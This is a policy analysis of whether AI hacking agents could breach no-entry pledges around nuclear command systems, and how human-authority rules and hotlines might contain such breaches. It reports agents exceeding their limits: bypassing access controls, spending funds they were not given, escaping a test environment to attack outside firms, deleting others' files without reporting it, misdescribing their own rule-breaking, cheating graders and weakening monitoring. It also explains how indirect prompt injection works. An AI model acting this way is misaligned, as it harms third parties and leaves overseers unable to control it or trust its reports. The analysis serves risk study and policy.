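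Testing is harder than for a website because the system must always pass on a genuine order and never pass on a false one. A repair that makes one of these failures less likely can make the other more likely. The US Air Force requires nuclear certification for software that performs nuclear functions, so a change may need a new review. Maintenance crews then have to carry the update across an air gap, perhaps to missile silos spread over several states or to submarines that spend months on patrol.

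The system also has to keep working during repairs. A government cannot take missile warning offline for a day, as a company might with its website. Operators can update one backup at a time, but this leaves fewer backups while they work and means running old and new versions side by side.

Slow installation limits the benefit of faster discovery. If defenders take 6.9 years on average to find a flaw and another year to install the repair, an exploit lasts 7.9 years on average. Finding flaws ten times as fast reduces this to about 1.7 years, less than a fivefold improvement. If the defender has not yet found the flaw, the intruder's exploit will also work for at least the year that installation takes, so the 23.5% chance of survival in the table would become nearly 100%.

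Operators might also freeze all updates during a crisis, for fear of an outage like the NSA's. The risk of losing an exploit in those 30 days would then be well below 11.2%. A freeze would give the intruder less reason to strike early, but it would also leave known flaws unpatched when an attack was most likely.

Defenders have quicker options than a full repair. Several web hosts responded to the cPanel flaw within hours by blocking the network ports that attackers needed. Operators of NC3 could disconnect a vulnerable component or filter the messages that reach it, if another route could carry the traffic. Backup routes would therefore help operators repair flaws as well as survive attacks.

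AI-assisted repair should help most before a system enters service. While engineers are still writing the software for a programme such as Sentinel, they can search it for flaws thousands of times and fix what they find without taking weapons off alert or repeating a certification. For equipment already in silos and command posts, an AI search may mostly produce a long list of flaws that operators cannot fix soon. That list would be a valuable target for a foreign intelligence service.

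### Repairing a flaw does not remove a foothold

If the radar maintenance company in the earlier example repairs its drawing program, nobody can use that flaw to get in again. But the intruder who has already used it has working passwords and a foothold on the station's network, so they no longer need the flaw.

The same problem arose after the autumn's emergency repairs. *After Black October* (Lojo, 2026) advised organisations that had patched PHP to also investigate earlier attack attempts. cPanel's makers published a separate program to search for signs of a break-in, because installing the patch would not reveal one.

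The survival rates in the table therefore apply only to exploits, and a foothold can last much longer. A foothold ends when the defender finds it, replaces the equipment or changes something the intruder depends on, such as a password. An update may end a foothold by accident, though an intruder already inside might be able to prepare for the update.

A government that expects faster repair has a reason to use its exploits sooner. If an exploit will probably stop working within a year, the government can use it now to gain a foothold in a rival's network, or hold it in reserve and risk losing it. When exploits lasted seven years on average, it was easier to leave a rival's network alone in peacetime and break in only if relations worsened. The incentive is strongest while attackers can still find flaws that defenders have not closed, and it would fade if defenders closed nearly all of them.

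In the inequality *V* > *C* + *dL*, faster repair lowers the value of access that depends on exploits (*V*) and raises both the cost of keeping it (*C*) and the chance of discovery (*d*). These changes make a no-entry pledge easier to accept. The rush to plant footholds has the opposite effect, so timing matters. An early pledge could keep governments from turning short-lived exploits into lasting access, while a later one would also have to commit them to withdrawing from networks they had already entered.

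## Could an AI agent break a pledge without its government's order?

AI agents have already broken into systems that nobody told them to enter, including an Australian government health portal. No public case involves a military network, and an agent could not easily enter an isolated nuclear network by accident. An unauthorised breach is most likely at the edges of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, where nuclear and ordinary traffic share equipment. The risk grows with the number of agents a government runs.

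Suppose a government has made a no-entry pledge and intends to keep it. Its cyber command sends an AI agent to map the network that a rival's armed forces use to order fuel and spare parts. The agent starts from a foothold in a haulage contractor's office. Its operators do not know that, at one air base, the same router carries supply requests and launch orders for a bomber unit.

### A goal stated too broadly

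The operators tell the agent to identify every system that the supply network depends on. The network depends on the router, which takes its settings from a management computer inside the bomber unit's command post. The agent logs in to that computer to complete its map, so its government has broken the pledge even though the agent followed its instructions.

Agents have overreached like this in ordinary computing work. Verma and Tkeshelashvili's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, when asked to end one evaluation job, shut down other jobs too. The paper adds that such failures can happen without strong evidence that a model has hidden goals. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent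 deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

A military order might contain the same kind of gap, but this is conjecture. Planners and lawyers would probably review an operation against a nuclear rival more carefully than an engineer reviews a clean-up task. They could also explicitly forbid the agent to enter nuclear systems, but that would help only if the agent could recognise them.

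### A protected network mistaken for an ordinary one

Under that prohibition, the agent reaches the management computer and finds a serial number in place of a name, along with a list of router settings. Nothing mentions bombers, because the rival has no reason to label its nuclear equipment for intruders. The agent therefore classes the computer as part of the supply network and logs in.

Human operators can also misclassify a system. An agent could read every document it finds, in any language, and might notice a clue that a person would miss. But it may pass through hundreds of machines before anyone reviews its work, so one wrong classification can lead to many intrusions.

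The government could give the agent a list of addresses to avoid. But the list would reveal what the government's spies know about the rival's NC3, and the rival might obtain the list by capturing the agent's files. Officials might therefore withhold it from the people who run the agent.

The closest evidence is AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. AISI gave models hacking tasks with a defined target and a set of rules, and every model it tested sometimes went outside these limits. Some attacked systems other than the target, including the one they were running on. When AISI asked about these actions afterwards, the models often described them as allowed. AISI thinks some may have misunderstood the rules, but its tests cannot reliably distinguish a misunderstanding from an excuse.

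An agent might also mistake a real network, such as a command post's, for part of a test or exercise, and might then ignore limits it would otherwise follow. Verma and Tkeshelashvili note that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. No public evidence shows an agent making this mistake in a military operation.

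### Spread through shared systems

The agent could also affect NC3 without logging in to any nuclear system. Suppose it hides a tool in the server that updates the base's routers, so that it can return later. The server then sends an altered update to every router on the base, including those inside the command post.

An AI agent can cause damage just by mapping a network. It finds machines partly by sending a short message to each possible address and waiting for a reply. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to securing industrial control systems describes one such scan that made a robotic arm swing unexpectedly, and another that froze a chip factory's controls and ruined $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. Old military equipment might react just as badly, and a mission meant only to gather information would then break a no-disruption pledge.

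Governments had trouble containing their cyber operations long before AI agents existed. The developers of Stuxnet tried hard to limit its effects. The part that damaged centrifuges ran only if it found a particular arrangement of Siemens controllers and motor drives. An infected flash drive could pass the worm to only three computers, and the worm was programmed to stop spreading in June 2012. But the part that spread did not check whether a computer was connected with uranium enrichment. The security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010, roughly 40% of them outside Iran.

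*The New York Times* reported in 2012 that a programming error had let the Stuxnet worm leave Natanz on an engineer's computer. Symantec's data instead indicated that the infections began at five Iranian organisations, so the worm may have spread from the companies its developers used to reach Natanz. Either way, it reached tens of thousands of computers its developers had no interest in.

Stuxnet's developers targeted it carefully, so its stray copies did little harm. That targeting would have helped them keep a no-disruption pledge but not a no-entry pledge, which even a single harmless copy on a protected computer would breach.

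Stuxnet's developers could read their code and test what it would do. An agent chooses its actions as it goes, so nobody can list them all beforehand. But a government can stop an agent that runs on the government's own computers by disconnecting it, while Stuxnet's developers could not recall the copies that had escaped.

### Breaking a rule to finish the task

In another version of the mission, the agent knows that the management computer is off limits. The agent's map is complete except for one list of fuel depots, which is stored only on that computer. The agent notes the rule in its written reasoning, concludes that reading one list will do no harm, and logs in.

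OpenAI's disclosures contain several civilian cases like this. By mid-October 2026 the company had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, a government website blocked an agent's request for data. The agent bypassed the access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed figures, although it had repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. In another, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. In its reasoning, the agent had questioned whether it had permission, then concluded that the money was "effectively abandoned".

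The breach in Australia had the clearest diplomatic consequences. In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a public website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* that the agent could read non-public files and write files to an internal server. OpenAI said the information the agent accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and neither the company nor the government found evidence that it had opened patient records. The agent may also have reached three other systems, two in health and one dealing with crime statistics.

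OpenAI discovered the breach in August, during a review of its models' behaviour in training and testing, and told the Australian government on 10 September. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay and how the company had notified the government. If the agent in the example went unnoticed for as long, the rival might find it first and ask officials to explain an intrusion they did not know about.

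In a similar case in July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, said the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype. Kristen Moore, a scientist at the Australian research agency CSIRO, stressed that nobody had told them to attack an outside organisation (Scimex, 2026). The intrusion lasted for days, and OpenAI noticed only well after others had contained the threat and alerted the FBI, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

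Training may help explain this behaviour. Developers improve agents partly through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each attempt and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If an agent cheats and the scoring program misses it, the training rewards the cheating. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has suggested that this happened before the Hugging Face break-in. In the hospital case, the automated grader did not consistently flag the agent's behaviour and marked some of its answers correct, which shows how training could reward cheating.

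AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) points to similar incidents during tests by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI itself. AISI then simulated such tests, with no real targets, and found that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that would normally block such attacks, so the result shows what the model attempts, not what the public version would achieve.

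Asking an agent whether it broke the rules is unreliable. In AISI's study of cheating, models that cheated did not consistently admit it and often left no trace of it in their written reasoning. Agents have also sometimes weakened safety monitoring, so a record that shows no violations is only partial evidence that none occurred.

### What Gray Swan measured

Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models, published the broadest comparison of cheating rates in early December 2026. It gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Faisal reports that the scenarios covered 11 computing environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating included tampering with the scoring program, reaching the goal in a way that undermined its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the share of runs in which each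 model cheated, averaged across the 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The low rates at the top suggest that developers can greatly reduce cheating. AISI found that more capable models did not clearly cheat more, and concluded that the details of training matter. GPT-6.2 Astra's good result is compatible with the simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra, because Gray Swan tested the later model on everyday work, while AISI gave the earlier one hacking tasks.

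These figures don't measure the chance that a military agent would enter a nuclear network. A cheating run might only involve fooling a scoring program. A military might use a different model and remove the training that makes commercial models refuse to hack, since its agent has to break into networks. That agent would need to attack permitted targets and leave forbidden ones alone, which Gray Swan's everyday tasks hardly test. The military rate could also be much lower than the commercial one, because most missions would never come near a nuclear system.

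### An agent under someone else's control

A language model receives both its orders and the material it reads as text, and it can mistake that material for an order. Suppose someone leaves a maintenance note in the haulage contractor's shared folder saying that all users must confirm their settings on the management computer. The agent reads the note while making its map and follows the instruction. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection.

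A third state or a militant group might do this to provoke a crisis between two nuclear powers. The rival's own security staff might also do it to lure a suspected intruder into a place where its presence would cause a scandal.

Hijacking agents this way works in tests. According to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models in a competition whose results it published in March 2026, and they succeeded against every model. In a wider Gray Swan contest that November, between 0.3% and 11.4% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Even a 0.3% success rate gives little protection against a persistent attacker. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts, and about a 95% chance in a thousand.

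The attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign also misled an AI agent, but they were customers who could give it instructions directly. Taking over a government's agent during a secret mission would be harder, because the hijacker would have to know the agent existed and guess what it would read. The rival's staff could do this most easily, since they control the files on their own network. No one is publicly known to have steered a state's agent into a protected network.

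### A defensive agent that strikes back

The government in the example also uses an AI agent to protect its own supply network. A criminal group takes over a computer at the rival's air base and, to hide its own location, uses it to break into that network. The agent detects the intruder's commands coming from the air base computer. Its operators have allowed it to disable the source of an attack, so the agent breaks into the computer and shuts it down. That computer manages the shared router, so the bomber unit loses its link.

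Software on many networks already blocks suspicious traffic automatically, without affecting anyone else's equipment. Automated retaliation is much less well documented. In 2014 Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked NSA documents, told *Wired* that an NSA programme called MonsterMind would automatically detect and block attacks and could retaliate without human involvement. He worried that attackers who routed their operations through another country could make it retaliate against the wrong one. The NSA declined to comment, and no public record shows such a system striking back.

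The usual argument for automation, that people are too slow to respond to AI attackers, justifies automated blocking better than automated retaliation. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest complete takeover of AISI's Zero Energy network took more than five hours. An intruder might do serious damage within seconds of reaching the right machine, but the defender can limit this by cutting the connection. Breaking into the attacker's computer can usually wait until someone has checked whose it is.

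If both countries automated retaliation, one mistaken response could trigger another before officials on either side understood the first. This danger is conjectural, and it is the easiest of these dangers to avoid because a government can restrict its defensive agents to its own networks.

### Small chances over many runs

A government might accept a tiny risk on each run of an AI agent and still face a large one overall. Suppose, for illustration, that each run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending in a protected network. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one breach in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ, which is about 9.5% for 10,000 runs and 99.995% for a million.

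A cyber command could reach 10,000 runs fairly quickly if it gave agents much of its routine network mapping and counted each short task as a run. Anthropic's researchers used about a thousand runs to search OpenBSD for vulnerabilities, though they kept those runs on isolated computers.

Real runs would not be independent, because copies of an agent share training and often have the same instructions and mistaken map. The copies may also influence one another. Nolan (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki and used it as a message board. If one agent found a way through the shared router and left a note about it, others could follow.

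Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that the agent has a hidden flaw, such as treating every router as part of the supply network. If it has the flaw, 1 run in 1,000 enters a protected network, and otherwise none does. The average risk per run is still 1 in 100,000, so the expected number of breaches does not change.

| Runs | Expected breaches in either case | Chance of at least one, independent runs | Chance of at least one, shared flaw |
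|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | About 1% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63.2% | About 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% | About 1% |

With a shared flaw, breaches are less likely to happen at all, but they come in clusters. If the flaw exists, 10,000 runs would produce about ten breaches and a million would produce about a thousand. A rival that found ten intruders in its nuclear networks in the same month would struggle to believe they were accidents. Using several different models would reduce this danger without removing it. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, found that 15 to 50% of attacks also worked on other models.

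The government could limit the number of breaches by stopping its agents after the first, but only if it noticed that breach. OpenAI took roughly two months to find the Australian breach, and an equally slow cyber command might complete thousands more runs in the meantime.

Testing cannot easily establish the real risk. To be 95% confident that the chance of a breach is below 1 in 100,000, a government would need about 300,000 independent test runs without one. The tests would also have to resemble a real mission, which is difficult when the rival's network is secret and the agent may detect signs that it is being tested.

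### What would keep an agent out

In most of the recorded incidents, the agent started with a live internet connection or found a way to get one. The core of a nuclear command system is usually not on the internet. In the example, an agent that entered through the haulage contractor could not reach an isolated launch centre, because no connection leads there.

Agents are therefore much more likely to accidentally enter the outer parts of NC3, such as shared satellites, supply systems and maintenance companies. They would be less likely to break a pledge that covered only core systems, although an intrusion into a shared router could still alarm the rival.

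Militaries can also restrict their agents more tightly than an AI company restricts an experiment. They can approve a short list of targets, remove tools that change settings or copy code to other machines, and send all the agents' traffic through a gateway that blocks addresses not on the list. After its incidents, OpenAI blocked its models from using the live internet during training and evaluation. A military could do the same in testing, but an agent on a real mission has to contact its target.

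Governments have their own reasons to accept such limits. Torges (2026) argues in *Single points of failure in military AI command* that militaries have a strong incentive to limit how much any one compromised system can reach, because this protects the commander's control. The paper is about AI that directs military forces, not AI intruders, but the same incentive applies to espionage, because an agent that strays into a nuclear network may expose a foothold that its government spent years acquiring.

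These controls have gaps once the agent is inside the rival's network. The gateway at home can monitor only the connection to the contractor's computer and cannot block the steps the agent takes from there. The operators would have to build the limits into the tools they install on that computer, so that each tool could contact only addresses they had approved.

Such a tool would suit an agent that has to read one known database, but it suits a mapping mission badly because that mission is meant to find machines nobody has listed. The operators could make the agent stop at each new machine and wait for approval, which would slow the work from hours to days or weeks. At the air base, they would see the same serial number as the agent and would still have to work out that the computer belonged to a nuclear command post.

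## Can rules on human authority and incident hotlines contain an unauthorised breach?

Rules on human authority can make unauthorised breaches rarer, and a hotline can carry an explanation within minutes, but neither gives a rival much reason to believe the explanation. After the breach at the air base, the government would have to persuade its rival that nobody had ordered the agent into a bomber unit's command post, even though a government that had given the order would also deny it.

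### What Sisson and Jiang proposed

*Advancing human control of military AI*, published by the Brookings Institution in September 2026, contains proposals by Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang, who took part in a US-China dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. According to Reuters, Sisson argued that only humans should have the authority to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed red lines against AI autonomously attacking nuclear command systems and against AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons. He also called for protections for energy, finance and healthcare, a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and a dedicated US-China military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government had publicly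 endorsed these ideas by mid-September.

Sisson's rule is about who starts an attack, while Jiang's is about how it proceeds. If an officer tells an agent to cut the link to a missile base and the agent does the rest alone, a human has initiated the attack, as Sisson requires. Whether the agent has attacked autonomously depends on a definition the two countries have yet to write.

Both rules permit an attack that a human orders and supervises. Missile crews would lose contact just as they would if an agent had acted alone, so the rules guard against accidents but not against deliberate attacks on NC3. This also makes the rules easier to accept. The American experts in the Carnegie project wanted to keep cyber options for a war with China, and a rule on human authority would let them.

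An earlier proposal would also restrict some ordered attacks. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang (2026) suggested in May that the two countries explore a commitment not to attack each other's AI systems within NC3. The commitment would cover data poisoning, which means corrupting the data an AI system learns from or analyses. He also wanted them to explore ways to avoid attacking dual-use systems when an attack could cause a misunderstanding. The table applies the core of each proposal to four acts.

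| Act | Sisson, September | Jiang, September | Jiang, May |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer orders an agent to cut a missile base's link | Allowed | Allowed if the officer has meaningful control | Allowed unless the target is an AI system |
| An agent cuts the link without an order | Barred | Barred | Allowed unless the target is an AI system |
| An officer orders the poisoning of data used by a warning system's AI | Allowed | Allowed if the officer has meaningful control | Barred |
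| An agent enters without an order and only reads | Depends on the meaning of "attack" | Depends on the meaning of "attack" | Depends on the meaning of "attack" |

### Three kinds of approval

"Human authority" could mean that a person approves each action, a whole campaign or a standing rule. If the agent at the air base needed approval for each action, it would stop before every login and ask its operator. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* points out that a process like this can run no faster than its human approver. The delay matters when a defender has seconds to respond, but an intelligence operation against NC3 can take months and can usually wait for an answer.

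Operators' limited attention is a bigger problem than speed. An operator who receives 1,000 approval requests in an eight-hour shift has about 29 seconds for each, and will probably start approving them by habit. The operator may also know only what the agent has reported about the target.

Keeping a human "in the loop" of nuclear decisions traditionally meant that people checked the information from command systems and dealt with technical faults, as well as making launch decisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”*. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, cites the usual example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was false. Petrov later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than the five missiles on his screen. An operator who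 approves an AI agent's next login seldom has outside knowledge of that kind.

Under campaign approval, an officer signs an order to map a rival's supply network, and the AI agent chooses the thousands of steps that follow. If the agent enters a bomber unit's computer, its government can claim it kept control by arguing that a human authorised the operation, or deny responsibility by arguing that no human authorised this particular attack. The drafters could prevent this by requiring the approval to name each NC3 network that the agent may attack. Entering any other NC3 network would then break the rule, whatever the agent's general orders.

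Human authority is weakest when an agent acts under a standing defensive rule. An officer might sign a rule in January that lets an agent disable the source of any attack, and in August the agent might apply it to a computer that criminals have taken over. The officer would have authorised the response seven months earlier, without knowing the target. Jiang argues for a hotline partly because one side's automatic response could look like an attack to the other. A pledge could accept standing rules for blocking traffic on a state's own networks and require a fresh human decision for any action beyond those networks.

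The Asser Institute's *DILEMA Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military* criticises "meaningful human control" for overlooking how humans and AI systems influence each other. The criticism applies to all three kinds of approval, because an agent's map can shape what the officer thinks there is to approve. A definition could partly address this criticism by requiring someone to check the target against information that did not come from the agent.

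### A weapons directive that leaves out cyber

The main American policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, would not settle any of these cases. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The original 2012 version excluded autonomous cyber systems, and the January 2023 revision kept that exclusion, though a later revision may have changed it.

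Under the 2023 text, an autonomous drone built to bomb a warning radar might need a review, but an AI agent built to disable the radar's computers would not need that review. Other rules govern who may approve American cyber operations, but most are secret, so a rival cannot rely on them as evidence of restraint.

In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, China defined "unacceptable" systems narrowly, as ones that are lethal, act without human control throughout a task and cannot be stopped, among other features. A hacking agent that an officer starts and can switch off would fall outside that definition. The two governments could therefore both promise "meaningful human control" over cyber operations without changing how they use agents. Jiang raised this concern in September, warning that identical language could justify different levels of autonomy.

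Each side might learn more from agreeing on cases than from agreeing on a phrase. In his May paper, Jiang proposed that officials compare their definitions of human control and the measures they use to maintain it. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, suggest breaking nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into separate steps to identify risks and acceptable red lines. Each government could say whether it thinks the air base agent was under human control, and at which step that control ended. But Sun Chenghao, who wrote that part of the collection, advises the two countries to deepen the principles they already share first rather than rush into substantive military talks.

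### Who answers for an agent that exceeds its orders

International law has long dealt with officials who exceed their orders. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed its articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat many of them as customary law. Under them, a state is responsible for an act if the act is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The state need not have intended the breach, unless the obligation makes intent a condition.

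Article 4 makes a state responsible for the conduct of its organs, which include its armed forces and intelligence agencies. Under article 7, this holds even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions, as long as they are acting in an official capacity. If an American cyber officer entered a Chinese warning network against orders, the United States would still be responsible.

Article 8 covers people outside the government, such as hired hackers, who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice required proof that the state had effective control of the particular operation. According to the Commission's commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions to a private group does not generally assume the risk that the group will carry them out unlawfully. A government could therefore escape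 responsibility for a contractor's actions more easily than for a soldier's.

These articles are hard to apply to an AI agent because it is neither an organ of the state nor a person. The simplest approach is to treat it as equipment. If a navy's missile goes off course and hits a neutral ship, the navy's government is still responsible because the sailors who fired the missile were acting for the state. On this view, article 4 covers everything the agent did after officers launched it at the air base, and the state cannot argue in its defence that the agent exceeded its instructions.

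State responsibility for a breach is harder to establish when a private company runs the AI agent under a government contract. Lawyers would have to decide whether the state controlled the company's operation, and whether anyone can have "effective control" of an agent that ignored its limits. If a third country hijacked the agent with a planted instruction, the intrusion might be that country's act, though the agent's owner could still be at fault for failing to secure it.

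A government might also plead *force majeure*, which article 23 limits to cases where an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes compliance materially impossible. The plea fails if the state's own conduct caused the situation or if the state assumed the risk. After OpenAI's incidents in 2026, a government could hardly claim that an agent exceeding its authority was unforeseeable.

This applies directly only to a legally binding pledge. NTI proposed political commitments, and breaking one is not in itself unlawful. The victim would have to rely on other rules, such as respect for sovereignty, and states disagree about whether spying on a network violates them.

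### "Our agent malfunctioned"

Even if the law holds a state responsible for an accidental breach, its rival's response depends heavily on whether the rival believes it was an accident. Xiao and colleagues warn that system failures may increasingly look like hostile intent. Just Security, an online forum on law and national security, published a related argument that cyber operations between rival states have rarely led to serious escalation, partly because human operators calibrated them carefully. A government that finds an intruder has therefore had some reason to assume that the other side chose how far to go, but that assumption may be wrong if the intruder is an AI agent.

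If governments too readily accept the excuse that an AI agent malfunctioned, they encourage cheating. In the earlier example, access was worth 100 and the expected loss from breaking in was 105 (5 plus a 10% chance of losing 1,000), so the government stayed out. If the rival accepts the excuse half the time and imposes no penalty when it does, the expected loss falls to 55 and the government gains by breaking in. To raise the expected loss back to 100, the rival would have to impose a penalty of 900 even when it accepts the excuse.

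If governments always reject the excuse that a breach was unauthorised, they may retaliate for accidents. The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, shows how hard it can be to explain an honest error. An American bomber hit the building and killed three Chinese journalists. American officials told Beijing that planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had used a flawed method to locate it, and that the databases meant to protect diplomatic buildings listed the embassy at an old address.

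China rejected the explanation, even though the United States apologised and later agreed to pay $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million for the building. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. But the two countries did not fight, so disbelief does not always lead to escalation. A Chinese government that suspected an attack on its nuclear forces would have had much less time to wait.

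A claim of malfunction gives the victim no information on its own, because an honest government and a dishonest one would both make it. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of discovered breaches are accidents. The victim should still put the chance of an accident at 30% after hearing the claim. Now suppose the victim demands evidence that an honest government can supply 90% of the time and a dishonest one can fake 20% of the time. If the evidence arrives, the chance of an accident rises to 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.14), or about 66%. If a dishonest government could fake it only 5% of the time, the chance would be about 89%. The victim's confidence should therefore depend far more on how hard the evidence is to fake than on how sincere the call sounds.

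### What could make the claim credible

A government can best show that its agent's breach was unauthorised by reporting it before the rival notices, because doing so gives up a foothold that a deliberate intruder would want to keep. It can do this only if it finds the breach first, and OpenAI took about two months to find the one in Australia.

A state that uses a hotline to explain a breach cannot easily forge the victim's own records. If those records show that the AI agent read one list of fuel depots and left, a mapping error is plausible. Code hidden in launch equipment, with the traces erased, would be much harder to explain as an error. Even then, the records cannot prove that anyone ordered the breach, because an agent may knowingly break a rule without orders.

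The sender's orders would be more direct evidence. Torges recommends cryptographic authentication so that military AI acts only on genuine orders, and a government could adapt this to show what it had ordered. Before each mission, it would calculate a digital fingerprint of the agent's instructions and deposit it with a neutral country. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the instructions, but if the government later had to disclose them, anyone could check that they matched. A government might deposit innocent orders and give the agent different ones, so the scheme would also need proof that the agent had run on the deposited orders. No state is publicly known to use such a system.

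During a crisis, officials may not have time to examine any of this. The sender could instead announce over a hotline that it will stop the agent at a stated minute, and the victim could watch the activity stop. This would help most if the agent were still doing damage. It would also prove that the sender controlled the agent, which a suspicious victim might hold against the sender.

Remedies can support the sender's claim that a breach was unauthorised when the evidence is inconclusive. The sender could withdraw, reveal how the agent got in so that the victim can close the route, suspend similar agents and pay for the damage. The law of state responsibility already requires a state to end a continuing breach and make reparation, whether or not it intended the act. If the same remedies applied to accidental and deliberate breaches, the sender would have much less to gain by lying, and it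 would be punished without the dangers of retaliation. But a government that had to reveal its methods after every honest mistake would be tempted to conceal its mistakes.

For emergencies involving unmanned equipment and space assets, Jiang suggests procedures like the accident investigations of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Under ICAO's rules, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that registered and built it can send representatives. The aim is to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. If the two countries extended this to AI agents, the country whose network was breached would lead, and the country that sent the agent would provide its logs. Neither would want to show the other its nuclear networks or hacking tools, so a joint inquiry is more realistic for a shared supply system than for a command post.

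### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin a government dialogue on AI. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported that the September talks would be the first official talks solely about AI since Trump returned to office, with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries could notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security.

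Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. Hours later the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to the passage quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries set up a dialogue on "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI, and agreed to create "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

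China's list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), contains the same two commitments. It also records that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The sentences on the incident channel do not define an incident, name the offices that will answer or set a response time. They also do not make the channel a military line, which Jiang had proposed. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes China's separate readout of the meeting as affirming that "AI must be kept under human control", a general principle that does not mention cyber operations.

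Bessent made a broader claim in a television interview the day after the November meeting in Shenzhen. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as adding that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

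Bessent's wording would matter greatly if it became a rule. "Any military decisions" would cover the agent that mapped the supply network, while "major military actions" might exclude all espionage. Requiring a human to be "involved" is also weaker than Sisson's requirement that only a human may start an attack. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

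### Would anyone pick up the phone?

Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that a hotline to Beijing would work when it was most needed. She points out that Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. In her view, nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leaders have settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". Similarly, in 1999 Jiang Zemin did not take Bill Clinton's call until a week after the embassy bombing. An intrusion that looked like preparation for a nuclear strike would give Chinese leaders a stronger reason to answer, but they would also have more to debate before answering.

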